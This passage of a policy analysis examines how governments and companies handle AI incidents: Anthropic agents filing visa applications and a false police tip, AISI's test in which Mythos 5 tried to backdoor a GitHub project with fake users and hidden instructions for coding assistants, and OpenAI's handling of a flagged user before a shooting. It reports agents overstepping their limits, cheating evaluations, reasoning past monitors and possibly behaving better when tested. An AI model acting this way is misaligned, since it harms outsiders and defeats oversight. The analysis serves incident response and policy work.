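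Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, and says it is changing its training to make this less likely. Persistence explains the visa applications fairly well, since the agents carried on after their practice sites had failed. It explains the false tip poorly, because Haiku 4.5 faced no obstacle and chose a harmful task when it was free to choose a harmless one. Training a model to stop at obstacles might therefore do little to prevent another false tip.

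The company describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. That seems right about the outcome, but in the police case the impact was minimal because a spam filter blocked the tip. If the tip had got through, a detective might have spent time on an invented witness, or told the victim's family about a new lead.

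### Who heard, and when

| Step | Visa applications | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| The agents act | One in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| Anthropic finds out | After a review of test transcripts | 28 September |
| Anthropic tells the agency | Early October | 7 October |
| The public hears | 9 October | 9 October |
| What had happened to the submission | Officials had processed none of the 20 | The site had marked it as spam |

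Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery in the Philadelphia case, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports the date of notification. By those dates, nobody knew about the tip for 72 days, and only Anthropic knew for the next nine.

In a statement, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records. They also said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The delay was actually closer to three months, and a strict reporting deadline would have removed only the last nine days.

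Anthropic told the police nine days after learning of the tip, much sooner than the 29 or more days OpenAI took to contact Services Australia. That was still slow for something so easy to explain, because Anthropic did not need to finish a technical investigation before asking the police to disregard one tip. On 6 October, the day before it told them, Anthropic had known about the tip for about eight days. That same day, its head of safeguards assured Australia's parliamentary inquiry that the company would have reported any intrusion in Australia within days. Anthropic may have wanted to finish its wider review and notify every agency together, but that would delay reports of the simplest cases until the hardest had been reviewed.

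The first visa application went unreported for at least four months, longer than either the Philadelphia tip or the Medicare intrusion. If someone at Anthropic had noticed in May that an agent had gone from a broken practice site to the real one, the company could have fixed the test before agents filed 19 more applications in August.

Neither agency was well placed to notice that a model had written these submissions. A visa office presumably often receives incomplete forms from people, and a police tip line receives false leads. The evidence was in Anthropic's test records. A duty on victims to report, like those in Australia's cyber and privacy laws, would not have helped here because the victims did not know they were victims.

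Anthropic says it notified each agency involved and briefed the White House on the federal, state and local cases. The company therefore identified and contacted the affected agencies itself, which a government office would normally do. This seems to have worked, but it depended on Anthropic correctly identifying every affected site. Another company might have notified only the agencies, and the White House would then have heard about a series of seemingly unrelated incidents.

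Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Two names came out almost at once when the police made their own statement and the New York Times identified the State Department, as Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) records. Secrecy made more sense for the servers on which Claude had run commands, since an attacker could have used the same flaws.

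### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September President Donald Trump and the chief executives of AI companies had already signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests nobody could enforce it in court.

On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, names its four leaders:

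- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it;
- Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and a vice chair;
- Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025;
- Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal government's personnel office the same year.

Clayton also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

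The task force was five days old when Anthropic published its report, and the visa applications became its first case. It demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents and cooperate with law enforcement. It called this "not optional", according to Cross. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) adds that the White House wanted corrective action as well as reports. The leaders warned all developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

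The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. This began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the members also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cyber threats, including those to critical infrastructure; biological and other dual-use risks; and "model control and accountability", the subject closest to the Anthropic incidents.

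Michael received the most important job for incident response, which is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and other problems. In mid-October no one had built the system yet, although the White House had already demanded immediate reports.

### What "not optional" can mean

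A presidential task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one. It needs a statute that gives the president or an agency that power. According to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg, the 15 October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Some coverage still treated the demand as law. For example, the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) said the White House "mandates" incident reports.

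The administration could look for that power in existing law. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies, to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A similar order could in principle cover incidents, but companies might challenge it in court, and issuing it would be awkward for Trump after revoking Biden's.

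The Federal Trade Commission offers another route, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company publicly promised to report incidents and then hid them, the commission might argue that the promise was deceptive. This use of the law is untested and would reach only companies that had made such a promise.

Criminal law is less promising. The main federal offences of lying to the government and making false statements in a visa application require a person to act knowingly. No one at Anthropic is known to have intended the applications or been aware of them when the agents filed them, so prosecutors would have the same difficulty as in the Medicare case.

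For now, the demand probably works as political pressure, which can be strong because large developers want government contracts and good relations with the White House. It will be weakest in doubtful cases and with companies that have little to do with the federal government, which is where a rule would help most. The word "immediate" is also ambiguous. It could mean within hours of the first suspicious log entry, or once a company understands what happened. Anthropic's nine days might satisfy only the second reading.

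The demand came after Anthropic had found these incidents itself, told the agencies and published an account. The White House responded with a warning about delay and responsibility. The police had good reason to complain, but another developer could conclude that it is safer not to search old transcripts very hard, particularly when no law requires it to search them.

### The October guidance

In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance that is the federal government's most detailed account of what a developer should do. NIST contributed through its AI centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA through its Super Intelligence Security Center.

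The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures, whether explicit or implicit, must serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The actions must also be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take them. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the guidance does not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The event can take place during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

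The visa applications fit this definition quite well, because the agents were supposed to stop before submission and didn't. In Philadelphia, the model broke no explicit rule against submitting forms, so the case depends on the word "implicit". The agencies give unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident that doesn't involve hacking, and a false witness statement seems to qualify. A company would have a weak defence if it argued that the action was partly instructed because it had told the model to invent tasks and perform them, because an instruction to do something on a web page is not an instruction to deceive the police.

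The word "significant" is harder to apply. One false tip in a spam folder may not be significant, but 20 visa applications might be. The agencies advise companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and leave a common scoring method to future work. Until there is one, two developers could classify the same event differently, and only one might think it worth reporting.

The guidance also covers near misses, in which a control incident was foreseeable or imminent but did not happen. Suppose that in the spring an agent had reached the live visa site, filled in every field and then stopped, as its instructions required. Nothing improper would have reached the State Department, and the company would have learned before the August applications that its practice environment could fail dangerously.

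The ten practices fall into five stages. Anthropic's conduct gives a rough idea of what each stage involves:

| Stage | Practices | The Anthropic incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation to respond. | In the Philadelphia test, the instructions did not rule out submitting forms |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors. | Nobody noticed the false tip for 72 days |
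| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. | Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and it turned off live internet access for internal evaluations |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. | Anthropic says access will stay off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Anthropic told the police on 7 October, briefed the White House and published its report on 9 October |

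Much of the first stage is ordinary security advice, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, but some of it responds to the way agents behave. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. They also recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels. OpenAI had failed to do this when its agents turned a package service into a message board.

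The agencies recommend restricting agents to a list of approved sites where possible. That would have kept the visa agents off the State Department's site, but it could not work for the Philadelphia test, which was designed to send a model to random pages. The agencies also suggest routing all network traffic through a monitored gateway, which suits such a test better because it could let a model read any page while blocking it from submitting anything. This would have been more reliable than a longer list of instructions, since it does not depend on the model's judgement about what counts as destructive.

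The second practice includes drills, outside auditors and a channel for affected third parties to report problems to the developer. Such a channel would help when a victim notices the problem first, as Hugging Face did in July, but it would not have helped the Philadelphia police, who had noticed nothing.

Anthropic was right to brief the White House as well as the affected agencies. When the affected party is a government agency, as in both these cases, contacting that agency follows the advice to coordinate with affected parties, but it is not enough to follow the advice to notify government. The police in Philadelphia, for example, cannot warn the State Department about a pattern they have never heard of.

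The guidance is also mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies say some practices may suit companies that only use such agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small, inexpensive model released in 2025, and filling in a tip form is a short task. A developer could follow the guidance carefully for its most advanced models and still miss an incident like the one in Philadelphia.

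### Several offices and no clear lead

For ordinary cyberattacks, federal roles are fairly settled. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, CISA leads technical help for victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence support. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* explain that a law known as FISMA requires civilian agencies in the executive branch to notify and consult CISA about information security incidents involving their systems.

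It is unclear whether FISMA covers the visa applications. The law defines an incident as something that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates laws, security policies or acceptable-use policies. A bogus application exposes no data, but it puts false information into a government system and probably breaks the site's terms of use. A cautious State Department official would call CISA, while another might just delete the applications. FISMA would apply much more clearly if Claude had run commands on a federal agency's server.

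FISMA does not cover the Philadelphia police, because they are a city force, and it puts no duty on Anthropic. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to require reports from private companies, but only from operators of critical infrastructure that suffer a serious cyber incident. Like Australia's laws, it leaves a gap when only the developer knows about an incident.

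Suppose a developer finds on a Saturday that its agent has run commands on a county's property-map server, and that the same agent may have visited hundreds of other sites. It could contact any of these offices:

| Office | Why the developer might call it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The county | It owns the server and can fix the flaw | It cannot warn other victims or examine the model |
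| CISA | It helps victims of intrusions and can alert other agencies | It has no general authority over AI developers |
| The FBI | Someone may have committed a crime | There may be no human suspect |
| NIST's AI centre | It understands models and co-wrote the guidance | It cannot order the developer to stop |
| The Super Intelligence Force | It has demanded immediate disclosure | It is a policy group, with no public sign of a round-the-clock operations desk |
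| Michael's planned system | Its purpose is to receive early warnings from developers | In mid-October Michael still had to build it |

A careful company would call several of them, as Anthropic did, but each might reasonably assume that another was in charge. The county would expect CISA to find the other victims, CISA would need the developer's logs to do so, and the White House might assume that a call to CISA was enough. No one on this list has a clear duty to combine the reports and decide whether the agent should keep running, so the developer would make that decision by default.

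Michael's system could solve the problem of where to call, particularly if one report automatically reached the other offices. Putting a defence official in charge has some advantages, because the Defense Department includes the NSA, can protect classified details and runs operations centres day and night. However, many affected bodies will be civilian or local, and some developers may be reluctant to give the military sensitive information about their models. CISA already has links with civilian agencies and local governments, so it would be a more natural first recipient for cases like the visa applications.

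The planned list of reportable events includes breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are familiar security problems and mostly involve a person attacking a system. The visa forms and the false tip were none of these, so they would have to be reported as "other issues". A jailbreak will usually fall outside the guidance's definition of a control incident, because someone has instructed the model to misbehave. If Michael's system and the guidance use different categories, staff at an AI company will have to work out during an incident which ones apply. Adding the guidance's definition to the reporting categories would be an easy improvement.

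### Three bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question of who leads by creating a regulator. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that members had put forward by 4 December, none of which is law. All three would establish a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, which already contains NIST. They would also let the government block dangerous models, so the regulator could do more than advise when it learned of an incident. The regulator would be the obvious recipient of incident reports, but Congress would still need to specify how it shares them with CISA, the FBI and any system that Michael builds.

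The proposals differ in how much the regulator would know before a company called it:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have fewer rules against which to judge an incident.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The regulator would already have studied that model if something later went wrong, but the Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic incidents all happened in tests or internal use, where approval for release might not help.
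- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might see the evidence of an incident without waiting for a report.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would matter in cases like Philadelphia, where it is easy to see who caused the problem even though it is hard to find a crime. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent such actions, but it may also make the company more guarded in its reports. On-site evaluators would partly offset this, since the government would no longer depend entirely on the company's account.

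None of the three would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to report to states such as California where those laws apply. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, the federal government would depend on voluntary guidance, White House pressure and Michael's system, whatever form that takes, until the second half of 2028.

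## United Kingdom: a government AI test that reached a real software project

In July 2026 an AI agent run by the British government tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests advanced models, had given the agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network.

AISI stopped the agent within about an hour of noticing a problem and told the public a week later. OpenAI took weeks to report the Medicare intrusion even to the Australian government. AISI could move faster because it controlled the agent, held the records and employed people who could read them, but it also had to investigate itself.

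### What the agent did

The exercise was a "capture the flag" challenge, in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a practice network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 43 runs used Mythos 5, including nine of those ten. The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

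In the worst run, the agent proposed a malicious change to a small network-scanning program on the code-sharing site GitHub. It invented a second user to vouch for the change and press the program's maintainer to accept it. It also emailed harmful downloads to developers and hid instructions where their AI coding assistants might read and follow them. This is a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software to reach the people who use it. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the attempt lasted 34 hours.

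SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent picked this maintainer because the maintainer's email address used a domain the agent had already seen in the test network's records. The agent wrongly concluded that infecting the project would get it into the target system.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the hidden malware while looking for projects that might improve his chances of an internship, and he posted a warning. According to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), the agent's two invented users insisted that he was mistaken, until he began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked again and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the runs, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly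 avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

### The conditions of the test

AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop the model from hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the model could do. The agent therefore did not break out of anything. Anthropic notes that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

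Other conditions were mistakes or omissions. In some runs, AISI gave the agent the instructions for a different, easier exercise, which made the task seem impossible within its limits. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had assumed that a model with safety training would not need that instruction. No system monitored the runs as they happened.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier attributes the behavior mainly to the instructions. He argues that the models seem to have found loopholes in the rules without breaking them, much as a genie grants a wish too literally. This explanation has some merit but can't be complete, because some agents attacked outsiders even when they had the right instructions for solving the task as intended.

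AISI also had some warning. On 21 July it published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, according to the dated list of posts on its website. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach the same day, and *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the British government was looking into it by 22 July. The first of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's own test took place on 25 July. Four days is a short time for a government body to change its procedures, but it is enough to postpone a test. AISI admits that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

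### What the replayed scenarios showed

AISI's researchers then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had done it. AISI (2026) introduced their results on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full study is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited it. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would hurt anyone.

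After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. This suggests that interviewing a model is not a reliable way to judge how it will act. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked after stating that an attack would cause harm.

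The model's explanations were also poor. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI planted by the testers, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training models to complete tasks encourages it, but they had no access to the training data needed to check.

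The main consequence for incident response is that monitoring may miss an agent that has convinced itself its victim is fictional. Some developers monitor agents by reading their written reasoning, and such an agent's reasoning may not look suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, which concluded that the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5 for this reason. In July, an odd pattern of network traffic exposed the agent, and that signal does not depend on what the model believes.

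To see whether the behaviour was a fluke, the researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the three newer Claude models in 1% or less.

The fall among newer Claude models looks encouraging, but those models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate its misbehavior, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It might be more careful if it thought the victims were real, but Mythos 5's record in July is a reason not to assume so.

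### Who knew, and when

| Who | When they learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| Demir | Between 25 and 28 July, while the agent was running | He read the code, but took its writer for a human hacker |
| AISI | Morning of 28 July | Its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from |
| GitHub | Between 28 July and 4 August | AISI told it |
| Anthropic | By 4 August | AISI told it |
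| The maintainer | AISI's account gives no date | AISI contacted the affected parties, with GitHub's help |
| Ministers | AISI's account does not mention them | Presumably through the technology department |
| The public | 4 August | AISI published its account |

Outsiders noticed the problem before the institute did. Besides Demir's warning, GitHub had suspended an agent's account for hosting malicious code, and the agent had appealed, according to SC Media. Neither Demir nor GitHub knew that the accounts belonged to a British government laboratory, so neither could have alerted it. AISI could have given GitHub a contact and a list of the network addresses its tests used, although the list would not have identified an agent using Tor.

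AISI staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alarm. They found the malicious change on GitHub and stopped every run within an hour. They also cut off the institute's access to four of the most capable models.

It is less clear how quickly users were then told. Insurance Business' *An American student just outed a rogue UK government AI attack* reports that Demir learned only weeks later that he had been arguing with an AI. AISI's account of 4 August implies that it and GitHub had already begun notifying users by then. Both accounts might be right if some users were told later than others, but AISI declined to comment further when Reuters asked. The delay did Demir no harm, but if a maintainer had accepted the code, a week's delay could have allowed it to infect users for that week.

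AISI's public account also does not describe how the news moved through government. A reader commenting on Schneier's post, apparently summarising AISI's longer technical report, wrote that the institute promptly brought in the National Cyber Security Centre, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre and its American counterpart. If so, Britain avoided the delay at Services Australia. But a blog comment is weak evidence, and this one does not mention ministers.

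### What AISI changed

In August, AISI promised to monitor tests as they run and to be able to block an agent's actions. It also promised finer controls on what its cyber exercises can reach. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, and they check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security work it had done and what remained.

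iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that nobody had caught. AISI also simulated the incident to test new models, and these simulations formed the basis of a warning about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, two months after the alarm. Few of the other bodies in these cases could have run such tests, because they require both the records of an incident and the ability to recreate it.

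AISI's reassurance that nobody can buy Mythos 5 in the configuration it tested is true only of the general public. iTnews points out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. Those organisations presumably need the same precautions that AISI has now adopted.

### Can a body investigate its own incident?

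AISI has been more candid than organisations that investigate themselves often are. It published the exact prompt it had given the agents, which Schneier contrasts with the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it named its own design choices among the causes. It also had practical advantages as the investigator: it has more people who can interpret a model's reasoning than any other British body, and it didn't have to negotiate for access to the logs.

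AISI would find it harder to answer convincingly who approved open internet access, whether anyone objected after 21 July, and whether the technology department should have been supervising the tests more closely. Six AISI employees wrote the October study and deliberately confined it to the model's alignment. That was a reasonable choice for researchers, but it means the most detailed work on the incident covers what was wrong with Mythos 5 rather than these questions.

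Anthropic's parallel assessment is a partial check, because AISI looks better if the model was at fault and Anthropic looks better if the test was. However, the two shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. AISI also depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access to future models, which gives it some reason to avoid a public dispute.

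In August AISI said it intended to have METR, the American nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face agents, conduct an independent review. By October AISI was sharing transcripts with METR. METR has the technical skill, but in August AISI was still settling the scope of the review with it, much as OpenAI had decided what METR could examine in OpenAI's case.

Several public bodies could have looked at part of the problem:

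- The National Cyber Security Centre could have examined the intrusion attempts and AISI's network controls, though it works closely with AISI and knows less about models.
- The Information Commissioner, who enforces privacy law against public bodies too, might have asked how the agent gathered and used personal details about the developers.
- The police could have considered the Computer Misuse Act, but they would have had the same difficulty over intent as in Australia.
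- A parliamentary committee could have questioned ministers and officials in public about who approved what. It would have needed technical help to read the transcripts.

Britain has permanent investigators for air, rail and sea accidents but none for AI. AISI's investigation and a METR review are probably enough for an incident that hurt nobody. If the code had spread to hospitals, AISI, a laboratory inside a government department, could hardly have led the inquiry into its own test.

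### Who would handle an AI emergency

AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory powers, although Dunton (2026) calls it a watchdog in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. If the July agent had been running at a company, AISI could only have asked the company to stop it.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and is not a regulator either. AISI and the NCSC divide the work sensibly in normal times. For example, the government's open letter to businesses about Claude Mythos relied on AISI's evaluation of the model, and the NCSC's chief executive published practical advice alongside the letter, according to The Record.

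Regulators hold most of the legal powers over companies, each in its own field, and they can act quickly when a risk clearly falls within that field. Within days of Anthropic's Mythos announcement, officials from the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Treasury and the NCSC were holding urgent talks about the danger to banks, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Nobody has equivalent responsibility for a volunteer who maintains a network scanner, even though banks may use that volunteer's code.

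In a larger emergency, Britain follows a lead-department rule. The department responsible for that type of risk plans for it and runs the response, and others support it. If the crisis is serious enough, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. COBR settles disagreements, but the legal powers still belong to the departments and agencies taking part.

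An AI emergency could fall to several departments at once. Suppose malicious code from an agent like the one in July had disabled hospital networks and then electricity suppliers. The health department would lead on the hospitals and the energy department on the power cuts, while the technology department would understand the cause. Each could do its own job well without anyone stopping the agent.

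The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a very broad power to make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law is not enough. In principle, these regulations might require a company in Britain to switch off a model. But ministers did not use the power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and it would be of limited use against a model running on servers in California.

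Official findings about weaknesses in these arrangements come mainly from broader inquiries. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, recommended that the Cabinet Office replace lead departments in preparing for emergencies that affect the whole system. A fast-moving AI failure across several sectors would fit that description. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found significant gaps in the cyber resilience of 58 critical government IT systems. About a third of the government's cyber security posts were vacant or filled by temporary staff. Some of these posts are for the people who would have to notice an AI agent in a government network, which nobody did at Services Australia.

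### A bill, a Cabinet committee and a compact

British governments have discussed an AI law for years. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill.

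Only a law could oblige companies to report incidents or give an official the power to stop a model, and it could also give AISI's tests an outside supervisor. But a British copy of California's law would not have covered the July incident, even with a lower threshold, because the California law imposes its duties on developers, and AISI is not a developer. A useful bill would cover whoever operates the agent, including government laboratories, and require them to report incidents to a separate body.

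On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced two other measures. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement called the Manchester Compact (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

The Cabinet committee could improve the part of the escalation path that AISI's account leaves out by deciding in advance which department leads on an AI failure that crosses sectors and how soon ministers must hear about it. Its decisions would bind ministers but not companies. It would also have to coordinate with COBR, because an AI policy committee may not be the right group to manage a crisis, and two groups that both report to the prime minister could each wait for the other to act.

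The Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The July incident shows the appeal of international rules. A British laboratory ran an American company's model, which attacked a project on an American platform until a student in Texas objected. Such a case would be easier to handle if each country had an agreed contact and all used the same definition of an incident. That definition would need to include cases where an AI system breaks its limits, as well as cases of harm, or it would not cover the July incident.

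But G20 agreements are not normally binding, and this one would need the support of both the United States and China. It would probably leave each country to decide who receives reports and what happens to companies that don't report. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants the international principles to come before a British bill. Until Parliament passes a bill, AISI will need developers' consent to test their models, and nobody in Britain will have a general duty to report an incident like the one AISI disclosed in August.

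## Canada: an account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the Canadian case the danger came from a person, whereas in the earlier cases an AI agent did something nobody had asked it to do. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had been writing about gun violence, and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same user, by then 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia.

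When a company fears that one of its users will attack someone, the police are the obvious people to tell. Reporting rules like California's or the EU's would not have covered this case, because in June 2025 nobody had been hurt and no model had escaped human control. OpenAI's staff had to decide whether what they had read justified calling the police.

### What OpenAI knew, and when the police heard

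Over several days, the user described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged the messages, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages signaled real violence to come and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but they decided not to. OpenAI banned the account for what it later called "furtherance of violent activities", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

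OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI may well have applied that rule correctly. US prosecutors allege that the shooter discussed preparations online with a man in Washington state from November 2025, five months after the ban, and have charged him with conspiracy. If she began planning at about that time, no attack was imminent in June. But the rule was a bad one, because imminence is a poor test for whether anybody should look into a teenager who has spent days writing about shootings, even if it is a sensible test for whether to send officers to a house that night.

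The parties dispute who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints filed on 2 September by people present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the police, but that the team in charge of public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, was involved. One complaint makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiffs believe the claim but do not know it first-hand. The evidence that staff disagreed is therefore stronger than the evidence about who made the decision.

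After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. The company found the account only after police had announced her name, as paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports.

After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, which also serves as the local police in Tumbler Ridge. An RCMP spokesperson confirmed this on 21 February, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, a day after the Journal revealed the debate inside the company. So the police learned of the chats about eight months after OpenAI's staff argued over them.

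An earlier call from OpenAI would have reached officers who already knew the household. They had visited several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from the home, The Wall Street Journal reports. The guns' lawful owner successfully petitioned for their return. A court filing in November alleges that the shooter used one of them, but the RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main weapon. The police already knew about the guns and the illness. If they had also known about the chats, they might have opposed the guns' return, or they might only have made one more visit.

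### From a flagged chat to a police force

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how a referral now works:

1. Automated tools scan messages and behaviour for signs of violence.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged messages in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on.
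3. For the most worrying cases, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police.

The company then has to find the right police force. It may know only roughly where a user lives, and users can disguise their location. The RCMP covers most small towns in British Columbia, but Ontario and Quebec have provincial forces, and many large cities have their own.

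A foreign company may also prefer to go through police it already deals with. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer whom police accuse of discussing plans to kill his son. The FBI told Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held the farmer for 54 days. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Each extra agency that relays a report adds delay and may leave out context that a local officer needs.

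OpenAI's threshold has changed less in wording than in how the company applies it. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, explained the change in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon:

| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | A credible and imminent risk of serious harm to others | An imminent and credible risk |
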